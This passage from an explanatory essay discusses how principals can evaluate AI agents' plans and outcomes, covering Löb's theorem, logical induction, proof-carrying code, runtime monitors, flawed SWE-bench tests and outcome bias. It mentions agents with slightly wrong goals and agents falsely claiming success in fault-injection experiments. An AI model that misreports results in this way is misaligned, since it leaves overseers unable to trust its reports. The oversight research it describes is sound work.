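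An odd step in an agent's plan may likewise be a clever shortcut or a blunder, and an evaluator who can't work out its consequences has to rely on an opinion of the agent. The comparison with chess makes AI agents look easier to trust than they are. Nobody writes down the rule by which a language model chooses its actions, so developers have to infer its goal from its training and behaviour. A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal would also reach that goal reliably, and its surprising steps would be bad for the principal.

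In very simple closed systems, such as noughts and crosses, people already know the best play, so no program can surprise them by playing better. In other systems, the difficulty of approving an agent without fully working out its plans also arises when one agent builds another or hands work to it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that the first agent must approve its successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, compute or do. The first agent needs a general reason for approval, such as "the successor takes only those actions that it has proved to be safe".

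### Löb's theorem

In a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that an agent may be unable to use that reason, even though it looks about as strong as one could ask for. In a technical report announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares took up the wider problem of how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions.

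Suppose an agent, the parent, reasons in a formal theory T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic. Its proposed successor will take an action *a* only after finding a proof in T that *a* is safe. Write Safe(a) for "*a* is safe" and □φ for "there is a proof of φ in T". From the successor's design, the parent can prove that if the successor takes *a*, then □Safe(a). To approve the successor, it also needs to prove

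□Safe(a) → Safe(a).

This says only that a proof of safety in T can be relied on. However, the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that such statements are hard to come by. In words, if one can prove in T that φ is true provided that T contains a proof of φ, then one can already prove φ itself in T. In symbols, with ⊢ meaning "proves":

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

Let *d* be the action of deleting the clinic's old database before copying anything, and suppose T contains a proof that *d* is unsafe.

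1. To approve the successor for every possible action, the parent must prove □Safe(d) → Safe(d) in T.
2. By Löb's theorem, T then contains a proof of Safe(d).
3. But T also contains a proof that *d* is unsafe.
4. So T is inconsistent. Anything at all can be proved in an inconsistent theory, and its proofs of safety are worthless.

If T is consistent, the parent therefore can't prove the statement it needs about *d*. Nor can it set *d* aside by proving that the successor will never find a proof that *d* is safe. That would amount to proving that T is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. For actions that are safe, the parent can prove the statement only where T already contains a proof that the action is safe. It would have to rely on those proofs one by one, which is the work the successor was meant to take over.

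*Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach, 2026) gives a short derivation that shows the source of the problem. It assumes that □φ → φ is provable in T for every φ, and uses a sentence γ equivalent to "there is no proof of γ in T".

1. If there is a proof of γ in T, then γ is false, because γ denies that there is one.
2. If there is a proof of γ in T, then γ is true, by the assumption.
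3. So there is no proof of γ in T.
4. That is exactly what γ states, so γ is true, and these steps are themselves a proof of γ in T.
5. So there is a proof of γ in T, which contradicts step 3.

None of this prevented the clinic's manager from approving the plan. Most people who use ordinary arithmetic also accept that anything provable in it is true. This assumption goes beyond what the theory can prove, and it lets them approve a machine that acts only on such proofs. The obstacle arises when the evaluator's theory is no stronger than the successor's, as when an agent approves a copy or an improved version of itself. Current agents don't choose their actions by searching for formal proofs, so the theorem matters more as a warning that "it reasons exactly as I do" can fail to justify approval even in a highly idealized case.

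### Weaker successors and stranger theories

Giving each successor a weaker theory than its parent's solves the problem for only finitely many generations. If T+1 is T plus axioms that T's proofs are correct, a parent that reasons in T+1 can approve a successor that reasons in T. Likewise, an agent that starts with T+10 can approve one with T+9, and so on, but after ten generations no levels are left. Starting from an infinite level doesn't help, because the parent still has to choose a lower level for its successor, and every such descent ends after finitely many steps. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, which is a drawback when the successor is meant to be more capable.

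Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to stop the countdown. One uses an endless series of theories, each with an axiom that the next theory's proofs are correct if a certain condition holds. The condition holds for every number, but the theories can't prove it for all numbers at once. This avoids the contradiction and lets every agent approve its successor. But if the series is built on ordinary arithmetic, its first theory proves that standard set theory is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes.

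The other construction uses an unspecified number *k* that falls by one with each generation, and an agent may rely on its successor's proofs as long as *k* is above zero. Outside observers can make *k* as large as they like, but the agent never learns its value. What it would mean for an agent to believe such a theory is unclear. These constructions show that the obstacle isn't absolute, but nobody would choose either as a description of how a sensible agent should think.

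### Probabilities in place of proofs

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to reasoning with probabilities. This suggests that an agent might assign a high probability to its successor's conclusions without having to prove that they are always right.

To do that, an agent needs probabilities for mathematical statements that it hasn't had time to settle. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities as it computes more. The probabilities work like prices in a market where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Very roughly, the market is a "logical inductor" if no efficiently computable trading strategy that risks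 a limited amount can earn unlimited profits from it (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, 2017).

Suppose the market kept pricing statements such as "the billionth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents. As far as anyone can tell, about one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sold a share in every such statement would make about 20 cents a share on average, without limit. In a logical inductor, the price must therefore settle near 10 cents for digits that nobody has had time to calculate.

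Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors place strong trust in their own reasoning. Roughly, a logical inductor's current probability for a statement, conditional on its later giving that statement at least 95 per cent, is about 95 per cent or more. A proof-based agent could not make the corresponding step from □φ (φ is provable) to φ.

Sentences like γ cause no problem here because prices can adjust. One example is the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price were clearly below 50 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy. If it were clearly above, the sentence would be false and they would sell. Over time the price therefore gets so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can profit from the difference.

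The guarantee is weak because it applies only to the long run. A market can set a wrong price on one day and still meet the criterion, because the error costs it only a limited amount. Demski and colleagues note that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Somebody deciding today whether to let an agent delete a database can't tell from the criterion whether today's price is wrong.

### Whether an agent would change its successor

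Having sound beliefs about a successor's conclusions isn't enough to decide whether to let it act. Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of that decision, so that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if agents that have them are never motivated to change them. The properties then repeat from one moment to the next, like tiles on a floor.

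Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations in a single calculation. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, it is easy to prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could get the same result by directly choosing the behaviour that the modification would produce. But this agent has already worked out everything it will do, so the proof doesn't address the problem of trusting choices that one can't foresee.

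In the other version, the agent decides each case as it comes, while uncertain about its other decisions. This is more realistic, but the agent may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it assigns probability *q* to picking green the other time, green is worth 10*q* dollars on average and red is worth 5(1 − *q*). When *q* is below one third, it picks red and may end up with $5 instead of $10, a weakness that gives it a reason to rewrite itself.

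Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent has no strict preference for self-modification under several assumptions. These assumptions rule out coordination failures of this sort and let each modification change only one future choice. The agent knows the rule by which it will choose later, but not the choices themselves, so the theorem does concern trust without prediction. But the agent must also know or overestimate how much its later choice will be worth. They compare this requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and concede that it nearly defeats the purpose.

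More recent work tries to relax these assumptions. *Communication & Trust*, Demski's 2025 follow-up, allows that any action might disrupt the agent's own computation. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims a version of the theorem in which the agent may undervalue its later choices, as long as the average shortfall approaches zero as it learns. That average can still include occasional large errors. An agent that made an error of size 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would have made 100 errors after 10,000 rounds, for an average of only 0.01, and would never stop making them. A decision that cannot be undone may fall in one of those rounds.

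These theorems are about whether an agent will stay as it is, which a harmful agent can also do. A principal wants to know whether to trust the agent in the first place. Demski and colleagues hope to extend their approach to that question, but say that tiling theorems have a long way to go before they can offer much practical advice. Demski plans to model human intellectual progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and to ask when the first should trust the second, according to *Abram Demski*, a page on the website of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers.

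### Plans that carry their own proofs

All these approaches try to approve an agent in advance. An evaluator can avoid much of the difficulty by waiting until the agent proposes something and then demanding a proof. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical, because each line has to follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Similarly, finding two factors of 8,051 greater than 1 takes some work, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

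George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) turned this into a practical scheme. Suppose the owner of a computer wants to run a stranger's program inside the operating system, where a faulty program could do a lot of damage.

1. The owner publishes a safety policy, for instance that programs may write only to a certain part of the computer's memory.
2. The stranger sends the program together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
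3. The owner's computer works out from the program itself a logical formula that, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy.
4. A small proof checker tests whether the supplied proof really proves that formula. If it does, the program can run.

The owner doesn't have to trust the stranger or know how the stranger found the proof. If somebody tampers with the program on the way, either the proof no longer fits and the checker rejects the program, or the altered program still obeys the policy.

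The checker can also verify a program without following it through everything it might do. Suppose a program copies the clinic's 40,000 records into spaces numbered 0 to 39,999, using a counter *i* that starts at 0. Each round, it stops if *i* has reached 40,000, and otherwise writes a record to space *i* and adds 1 to *i*. The proof only needs to show that *i* is always between 0 and 40,000. This is true at the start, and it stays true because the program adds 1 only when *i* is below 40,000. The program also writes only when *i* is below 40,000, so it never writes outside the reserved spaces. The proof would be just as short for 40 billion records. This is also why a tool such as Agentproof can check a rule on every path through a large workflow without following each path separately.

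Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here either, because an evaluator that has a proof of Safe(a) can accept Safe(a) without claiming in advance that everything provable is true. But somebody or something has to check every action as it comes up. An agent designing an automatic checker to do this in its absence would face the obstacle again, unless it reasoned in a stronger theory than the checker's.

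Such a proof covers only the policy, and it depends on the checker and the machine working correctly. Necula was mainly concerned with properties such as memory safety, which one can state precisely in terms of the program. The clinic's agent could have attached a proof that its plan never deletes a record it hasn't copied, but not a proof that patients would keep getting their reminders. Some good plans also have no proof that anyone could find in time, so an evaluator who insists on one will reject them.

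### Whether judging a plan is easier than producing one

Proof-carrying code works because checking a proof is easier than finding one. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI models from human feedback, argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that verifying work is much easier than producing it in nearly every field, including research. If he is right, people could make good use of proposals from AI systems that are better than people at making them.

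John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputed this later the same year in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello" and then ends. But checking whether an arbitrary program stops can be impossible, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method works for every program.

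Christiano replied that most people's confidence in checking comes from everyday experience, not from computer science. Reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing it. Investigators often catch a fraud with a fraction of the work it took to commit. Someone who hears two experts disagree can often work out which is right without becoming an expert.

Wentworth's example is correct, but an evaluator can avoid the problem by rejecting any program that doesn't come with a proof that it stops. The evaluator will then reject some good programs, but it never has to work out whether an arbitrary program stops. Turing's result is a problem for evaluators that must give the right answer about everything they are shown, and few evaluators of plans have to do that.

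Another of Wentworth's examples is harder to answer. Some portable air conditioners have a single hose that blows hot air out of the window. This draws warm air from outside into the rest of the building, which undoes part of the cooling. Buyers feel the cold air coming out of the machine and give it good reviews. Christiano thought that Wentworth exaggerated the defect, but the example doesn't depend on how large the defect is. A buyer who knew about the problem could check for a second hose in a moment, but most buyers don't think to look.

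The clinic's manager was in the same position, since somebody had to think of the reminder service before anyone could check it. So judging a plan includes coming up with ways it might fail, which isn't necessarily easier than writing the plan. Even when the test is obvious, an evaluator may carry it out badly, as GPT-4 did with graph colouring.

Christiano's point about experts suggests that having someone else look for the failures would be a partial remedy. A second agent told to find forgotten services might have named the reminders, and the manager could then have confirmed the problem from the connection log. If the second agent had found nothing, the manager would have learned much less, since that agent might have missed the same service as everyone else.

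## What a record of observed consequences can settle

A month after the clinic's move, the manager can look at what happened instead of relying on predictions. Suppose that, unlike in the original story, the manager has a complete and accurate log of every record in the new system and every text message that reached a patient. The log ends today, but some of the manager's requirements also cover the future, so whether the log can settle a requirement depends on how that requirement is worded.

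### Refuting and confirming a requirement

In 1977, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished two kinds of requirement. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, such as "no record is lost". A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as "this patient is eventually reminded". In this technical sense, "the agent never sends a text on a Sunday" is a safety property even if a Sunday text would harm nobody.

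One lost record permanently refutes the requirement that no record is lost, even if the clinic later restores it from a backup. No log can confirm this requirement, because a record could still be lost later. A log can confirm that the patient was eventually reminded, since one text is enough. But a month without a text doesn't refute that requirement, because the text could still arrive.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, turn this into a precise rule. Runtime verification compares the behaviour of a running system with a requirement, usually by means of a monitor, a program that reads the record as it grows. Bauer and colleagues write requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences of events that may go on forever. If *u* is the record so far and φ is the requirement, the monitor's verdict is

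- *true* if every possible continuation of *u* satisfies φ,
- *false* if no possible continuation of *u* satisfies φ,
- *inconclusive* otherwise.

They argue that a monitor with only two verdicts is misleading because it can't distinguish "permanently satisfied" from "not violated yet". For example, a rule might say that nothing bad may happen before a start-up routine has run. The rule is violated if something bad happens first, permanently satisfied if the routine runs first, and undecided until one of these happens.

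The clinic's equivalent is "no record is lost before the deletion is finished". Once the deletion has finished with every record in place, no later event can refute this. So a record of observed consequences can fully confirm some requirements on a plan that has an end, though it could never confirm "no record is *ever* lost".

A verdict of true or false is final because it holds however the record continues. The manager's approval of the plan was provisional, but the log could conclusively confirm parts of it if the log is accurate.

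### Adding a deadline

"Every patient is eventually reminded" is harder to settle than the same requirement for one patient, because new patients keep booking. In LTL it is

G(booked → F reminded),

where G means "at every moment" and F means "then or at some later moment". However many patients have received a text, the next one might not. And however long a patient has waited, the text might still be on its way. The verdict is inconclusive today and will be inconclusive on every later day.

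The wording is also too weak, since a text that arrives a year after the appointment would satisfy it. The manager wants every patient to be reminded within the seven days before their appointment. A single patient who reaches their appointment without a text is enough to show that this requirement was not met.

*Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) explains why a deadline has this effect. A requirement that something good will eventually happen is a liveness property. A requirement that it will happen within a set time behaves much like a safety property, because time keeps passing and the bad thing is the deadline going by with nothing done. Detecting a missed deadline requires a record that covers it. A log that ends on Tuesday can't show that the clinic missed a reminder due on Thursday.

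The manager could also limit the requirement to the 600 patients who have appointments in the month after the move. When that month is over, the manager can tell from the log whether the requirement was met.

| Requirement | Can a log refute it? | Can a log confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| No record is ever lost | Yes, as soon as one is lost | No |
| No record is lost before the deletion is finished | Yes, as soon as one is lost | Yes, when the deletion is finished |
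| Every patient is eventually reminded | No | No |
| Every patient is reminded within the seven days before their appointment | Yes, at the first appointment without a reminder | No |
| Each of 600 listed patients is eventually reminded | No | Yes, when the last of them gets a text |
| Each of 600 listed patients is reminded within the seven days before their appointment | Yes, at the first appointment without a reminder | Yes, when all 600 have been reminded |

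Adding a deadline to a requirement makes it easier to test but also changes what it requires. If a patient's only reminder is a text eight days before the appointment, the log shows that the requirement with the deadline was not met. The patient may still be perfectly happy, so somebody has to decide whether the deadline mattered.

### Requirements that no record can settle

In 2006, Pnueli and Zaks called a requirement monitorable after a record if some continuation would lead to a verdict of true or false. Bauer and colleagues adopt this definition and call a record "ugly" if no continuation could lead to a verdict. Every record is ugly for the requirement "every patient is eventually reminded", so the manager could switch the monitor off on the first day without losing anything.

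To see how common such requirements are, Bauer and colleagues built monitors for the 97 usable LTL formulas in a published collection of specifications from real projects. For 43 of the formulas (44 in a later passage of the paper), the monitor could only return "inconclusive". Engineers had evidently written many requirements that nobody could test by watching the system run.

Being monitorable is a modest achievement, though. It means that a verdict remains possible, not that one will come. People often assume that if nothing has gone wrong for a long time, the requirement is probably being met. For a safety property there is a good reason behind this, because any violation would show up in the record at some point. Bauer and colleagues give a formula for which the assumption fails:

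((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p,

where U means "until" and implies that *r* does happen.

Suppose *p* means that the old texting service reminds the day's patients, *q* that receptionists telephone them instead, and *r* that a new texting service has started. The manager's rule then requires either that the old service work every day forever, or that patients be reminded by text or telephone every day until the new service starts. If the old service never fails, the clinic meets the rule. If the receptionists telephone patients forever and the new service never starts, the clinic breaks it. In both cases the monitor returns "inconclusive" every day, so it never detects the violation in the second. A start date for the new service would solve the problem.

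Checks made before execution can do better here. Model checking examines every possible execution of a system, including endless ones, so it can prove that every patient will eventually be reminded. However, it requires a precise model of the system, and the proof covers only the clinic as the model describes it. A monitor works even when nobody knows the system's inner workings, but its log covers only one stretch of the actual clinic's past.

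### What the record leaves out

Even a complete log of texts, which the clinic in the original story lacked, would leave things out. Bauer and colleagues point out that the observed states of a system usually contain only a few variables of interest. The log might show 80 texts sent on each of two evenings but omit something that changed between them, such as the number of days left on the contract with the texting company. The manager therefore can't conclude that the third evening will be the same.

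Runtime verification usually assumes that the monitor can observe everything relevant. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019) drop this assumption and supplement the observations with what people already know about the system, for example from its design documents. If the manager had known that the reminder service read only from the old database, they could have concluded from the log entry for the deletion alone that the reminders would stop, before any patient missed one. Like the conditional guarantees that evaluators give before execution, such a conclusion holds only if the underlying assumption is true.

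With AI agents, the most convenient record is often the agent's own report. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call a result "verifiable" only if somebody can check it with evidence from outside the model's own account. They want this evidence to cover important side effects as well as success. After reviewing research up to August 2026, they concluded that the evidence that agents had gained new ways to act was better than the evidence that anybody could independently verify the results.

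### Tests that reject correct work

An outcome check needs its own specification, which can contain mistakes. Such mistakes were widespread in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for AI models that write software.

Each problem in the SWE-bench benchmark comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reports that some tests in the original 2023 version rejected correct changes. In 2024, OpenAI therefore had each of 1,699 problems reviewed independently by three expert software engineers, and kept 500.

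The model passes only if its change satisfies two sets of tests that it cannot see. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other passes on the old code and should still pass after the change, to check that nothing else broke.

OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems, which its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found that at least 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent) had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), 35.5 per cent of the audited problems had tests that required particular function names the instructions never mentioned, so working solutions that used other names failed, and 18.8 per cent had tests for unrelated features.

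OpenAI audited problems that a model kept failing, so the share with flawed tests among all 500 is probably lower. It would be 16.4 per cent if every problem outside the audit were sound. The audit was also likely to miss tests that accept *wrong* solutions, because models would tend to pass those problems, which would keep them out of the sample. The clinic's comparison of record counts could also accept a wrong result.

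Whale Alert also reports that the audit found models reproducing the original fixes exactly, which suggests they had seen them in training. A model that remembered the original fix would also know the unmentioned function name, so it could pass a test that an equally good, independent solution failed. This makes even the passes hard to interpret. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

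Some care went into these tests, since three experts had reviewed each problem. An outcome check is written before anyone sees the outcome, so its author has to imagine how a good result might differ from the expected one, much as an evaluator has to imagine how a plan might fail. When a result fails its test, somebody needs to look at the result itself before concluding that the plan was bad.

### Whether an action took effect

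It can be hard for an agent to tell even whether a command worked. Suppose the clinic's agent sends 600 patients a text about the new system, and the connection drops before the texting company replies. The agent gets the same error message whether or not the texts went out, so it risks annoying 600 people with a duplicate if it resends them, or leaving those people uninformed if it doesn't.

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, calls this operational ambiguity. It occurs when two situations look identical to the agent but have no safe next action in common. A more intelligent agent may guess better, but it can't guarantee the right choice without the missing information. Designers can solve the problem by giving the agent evidence that distinguishes the situations, such as a way to look up which texts were delivered. Or they can make one action safe in both, for example by having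 the texting company ignore requests to resend a message it has already sent.

Wang tested these remedies with agents running on three language models. Each pair of runs used the same task, starting state, fault and model, and differed only in the agent's tools. In the tests of postcondition checks, Wang made the tools sometimes report success when the required result was absent and sometimes report failure when it was already in place. In one run of each pair, the agent could check the system's actual state before making its final claim.

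Across 144 matched pairs, the check reduced the rate of incorrect final claims by 28 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 18 to 38), a net reduction of 40 claims. In a separate test of 27 pairs, where an action with several parts had only partly succeeded but the tool reported more success, the improvement was 52 percentage points.

The benefit depended heavily on the model. The reduction was 0.35 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and 0.48 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol could read the evidence from the check, but its final reports were already cautious enough to avoid this kind of mistake. A check may still be useful for such a model, because caution prevents false claims but doesn't tell the principal what happened.

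Because Wang deliberately introduced the faults, the results show how much a check helps when a tool's report is false, not how often that happens in ordinary use. Most of the experiments also used artificial systems that could be reset after each run.

Telling an agent to verify its work may not achieve much. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents on four scientific tasks, such as estimating galaxies' redshift, a measure of their distance, from images. The instructions ranged from no mention of verification to an order not to submit an answer unless the agent's own verification was convincing. Varying the instructions had little effect on how the agents verified their answers, but giving them a dedicated verification tool changed their behaviour substantially.

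A postcondition check on the deletion would not have helped the clinic. The deletion worked, and the missing texts were a side effect that someone writing such a check would have had no reason to cover.

### Plan, execution or assumptions

The manager can't conclude that the plan was bad just from learning that the reminders have stopped. In the early twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment can never refute a single hypothesis in isolation. Physicists need many other assumptions to derive a prediction, including assumptions about how their instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but physicists can't tell which from the result alone.

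The same logic applies to plans. Let

- P stand for "these steps meet the specification if the assumptions hold",
- E for "the agent carried out the steps as written",
- A for "the assumptions hold",
- M for "the observations are accurate".

If all four are true, the manager will observe that the plan met its specification. A report of missing reminders therefore shows only that

¬P ∨ ¬E ∨ ¬A ∨ ¬M,

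or in words, that at least one of the four is false.

At the clinic, P was true, since the plan was correct in the model. According to its log, the agent had followed the steps, so E was true as well. Patients confirmed that they had received no texts, which supports M. That leaves A, and the manager could use the connection log to confirm directly that the list of services was incomplete. The manager can therefore work out which claim failed, despite Duhem's problem, but only by gathering separate evidence about each one, because the missing reminders alone fit all four explanations.

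A good result is ambiguous too, because mistakes can cancel out. If the deletion command had silently failed, patients with existing appointments would have kept getting their reminders. Somebody who saw only the texts would have thought the plan was sound, because the failed deletion would have hidden its flaw.

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to separate some of these possible causes. Three measures in its Goal-Plan-Action (GPA) framework matter most here. *Goal fulfilment* is whether the agent's completed work satisfies the user's goal. *Plan quality* is how well the plan suited that goal, including its choice of tools. *Plan adherence* is whether the agent followed the plan, good or bad, so an agent can do well on this measure and still not solve the user's problem.

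For a manager who wants to learn about the plan, it matters a great deal whether the agent followed it.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent followed the plan | The plan worked this time, perhaps by luck | The plan or one of its assumptions is probably at fault |
| Agent departed from the plan | The departure may have rescued a bad plan | The departure may have ruined a good plan |

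Jia and colleagues applied the framework to records of a research agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web. Human annotators had marked 281 errors in the test portion of these records, and each error could fall under several measures. Only 14 concerned plan quality, while 65 concerned plan adherence and 128 concerned how the agent used its tools. This suggests that, on these tasks, the agent went wrong mostly while carrying out its plans. But the annotators found these errors by reading the agent's records, so they would have missed an error like the clinic's, where the record looks perfect.

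Jia and colleagues then used language models as judges, one for each measure. Together the judges found 267 of the 281 errors, while a single all-purpose judge found at most 154. The plan-quality judge was the least dependable. It caught 10 of the 14 planning errors but also raised 17 objections that matched no error the annotators marked. Jia and colleagues observed during their review that some of these may have been real errors the annotators missed. The plan-quality judge was also the least consistent when it graded the same record several times.

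The framework requires a record of the plan, which agents don't always leave. Jia and colleagues also studied a coding agent and a data-analysis agent whose records contained no explicit plan, so they could not assess plan quality or adherence. At the clinic, the manager could compare the agent's log with the four steps because the agent had submitted them for approval. Keeping the approved version takes little effort, and without it nobody can later tell whether the plan was bad or the agent failed to follow a good one.

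The framework also doesn't settle whether the language model or its surroundings caused a failure. Zhu and Cai attribute every result to a combination of the model, the software around it, the environment and the principal who delegated the task. Wiedmann and colleagues' experiments support this view. In their main tests, what the agent had been told about the task affected its results more than the model's size or the time allowed. The clinic's agent had received a list with one service on it, and a better model might have written the same plan from that list.

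### The plan nobody carried out

The manager may also want to know whether another plan would have been better. The manager can't learn this from the log, because it covers only the plan that the agent carried out. It can show that the deletion plan did harm, but not that an alternative would have done less.

Keeping the old database for a year looks like the better choice, mainly because somebody could have repaired the reminder service without losing its data, but the advantage is smaller than it first appears. Patients who had booked before the move would have kept getting their reminders. But new bookings went only to the new system after step 3, so patients who booked later would still have received nothing. The manager might also have taken longer to notice the problem, since most patients would have been reminded as usual at first.

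This comparison comes from reasoning about how the clinic works, so it depends on a world model, as the original approval did. It is better supported because the manager now knows about the reminder service, but it could still be wrong about something else, such as whether the supplier would have kept supporting the old database.

As Wang's matched pairs show, a direct comparison would require both plans to start from the same state and run on the same model with the same faults, so that only the plan differed. Experimenters can arrange this in a system they can reset, but the clinic has only one set of patients. The manager could come closer by moving one department at a time and trying a different plan in each, if the departments are similar and don't share services.

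The manager would still need to run each plan several times before crediting a difference in results to the plans. When Wiedmann and colleagues analysed their agents' scores, about 54 per cent of the variation among genuine attempts occurred between repeated runs of the same set-up. Two departments could therefore get different results from the same agent with the same plan.

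## How far an outcome should change the assessment

After learning that the reminders stopped because the list of services was incomplete, the clinic's manager still has to decide what to change. The manager could replace the agent, stop relying on the second language model that approved the plan, or avoid plans that delete databases. A single failure doesn't support these changes equally.

### What the outcome is evidence about

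An outcome can be evidence about the finished plan, future plans of the same kind, the agent that wrote the plan, and the evaluator that approved it. The manager has little left to estimate about the finished plan, because later events can't undo the missed reminders. How much the manager should revise the other three assessments depends on why the plan failed.

| Cause of the failure | Evidence against future plans of this kind | Evidence against the agent | Evidence against the evaluator |
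|---|---|---|---|
| An unlisted service used the old database | Strong: other clinics probably have unlisted services too | Weak: most agents given that list would have written the same plan | Strong: the review did not look for missing services |
| The agent entered the wrong file name and deleted the wrong records | Weak | Strong | Weak: the approved plan did not contain the mistake |
| A flood destroyed the new system's servers | Weak | None | Weak, unless the evaluator should have asked about backups |

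Past performance matters too. If this agent had already moved the records of a thousand other clinics without trouble, replacing it after one failure would make little sense. But nobody may have checked how the plans approved by the second language model turned out, in which case the manager would have only this failure to judge it by.

We often learn more about an evaluator from a failure than from a success. In a simple example, one proposed plan in five is bad, bad plans always fail, and good plans never do. A careful evaluator approves 5 per cent of the bad plans, a careless one approves half of them, and both approve every good plan. Of the plans each evaluator approves, 1.2 per cent fail for the careful one and 11.1 per cent for the careless one. So a failure is nine times as likely if the evaluator is careless, while a success is only slightly less likely (89 against 99 per cent).

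### Outcome bias

People often let a bad outcome count against a decision even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey tested this with five experiments in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In the first, 20 students read about 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead.

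The students rated the quality of thinking behind each decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average they rated the physician's decision 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the patient died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no, but as a group those seven had rated the successful decisions higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had also rated the successful decisions higher.

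People judging medical cases may suspect that the physician knew something more, so Baron and Hershey also had 40 people judge bets settled by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, winning raised the rating of the decision by 9.9 points. Even the result of the bet the person had turned down changed the rating by 5.0 points. In another experiment, participants judged physicians who only made the decision and left the operation to other staff. After a bad outcome, participants rated the decision lower and took that one piece of bad luck as evidence that the physician would be less competent in future.

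In the last experiment, the person who lost had made the better decision. 111 students were asked to imagine another student choosing a deck of cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other, the "mystery deck". In two versions of the story, the other student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching is sensible after a black card but a mistake after a red one, because a red card suggests that the mystery deck has more reds. Of the 29 students who read about two wins, 13 became more willing to let this person choose for them and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read about two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

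*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online. Each person saw only one outcome, whereas the original students had seen both. On average, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. The gap was larger than in 1988, but Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing the two designs directly. A database of replications, FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, lists no other attempt to repeat the 1988 study.

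Only 44 people in the replication said that the outcome should *not* count. Those 44 showed the effect too, but most of the others seem to have judged the physician by a standard they accepted, which is that the outcome counts. Calling their judgment a bias assumes that the outcome told them nothing about the decision.

Luck affects how people judge others, even when they can see exactly how hard those others worked. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding outcome bias*, found this in an experiment where participants could punish others for poor results. Using independent third parties as judges didn't help. Neither did letting judges control what they learned about luck, because they didn't choose to avoid that information. Hiring an outsider may therefore not be enough for a clinic that wants a fair review of the manager's approval. The clinic could also give the outsider only the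 papers that existed before the deletion.

### When an outcome is fair evidence about a decision

Baron and Hershey gave their subjects all the relevant information so that the outcome could add nothing. They accept that people reviewing real decisions rarely have all of it, and that an outcome can then be a clue to what the decision-maker knew. If all we know is that a space shuttle has crashed, it is reasonable to start by suspecting bad decisions. Outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to mislead others about what they knew.

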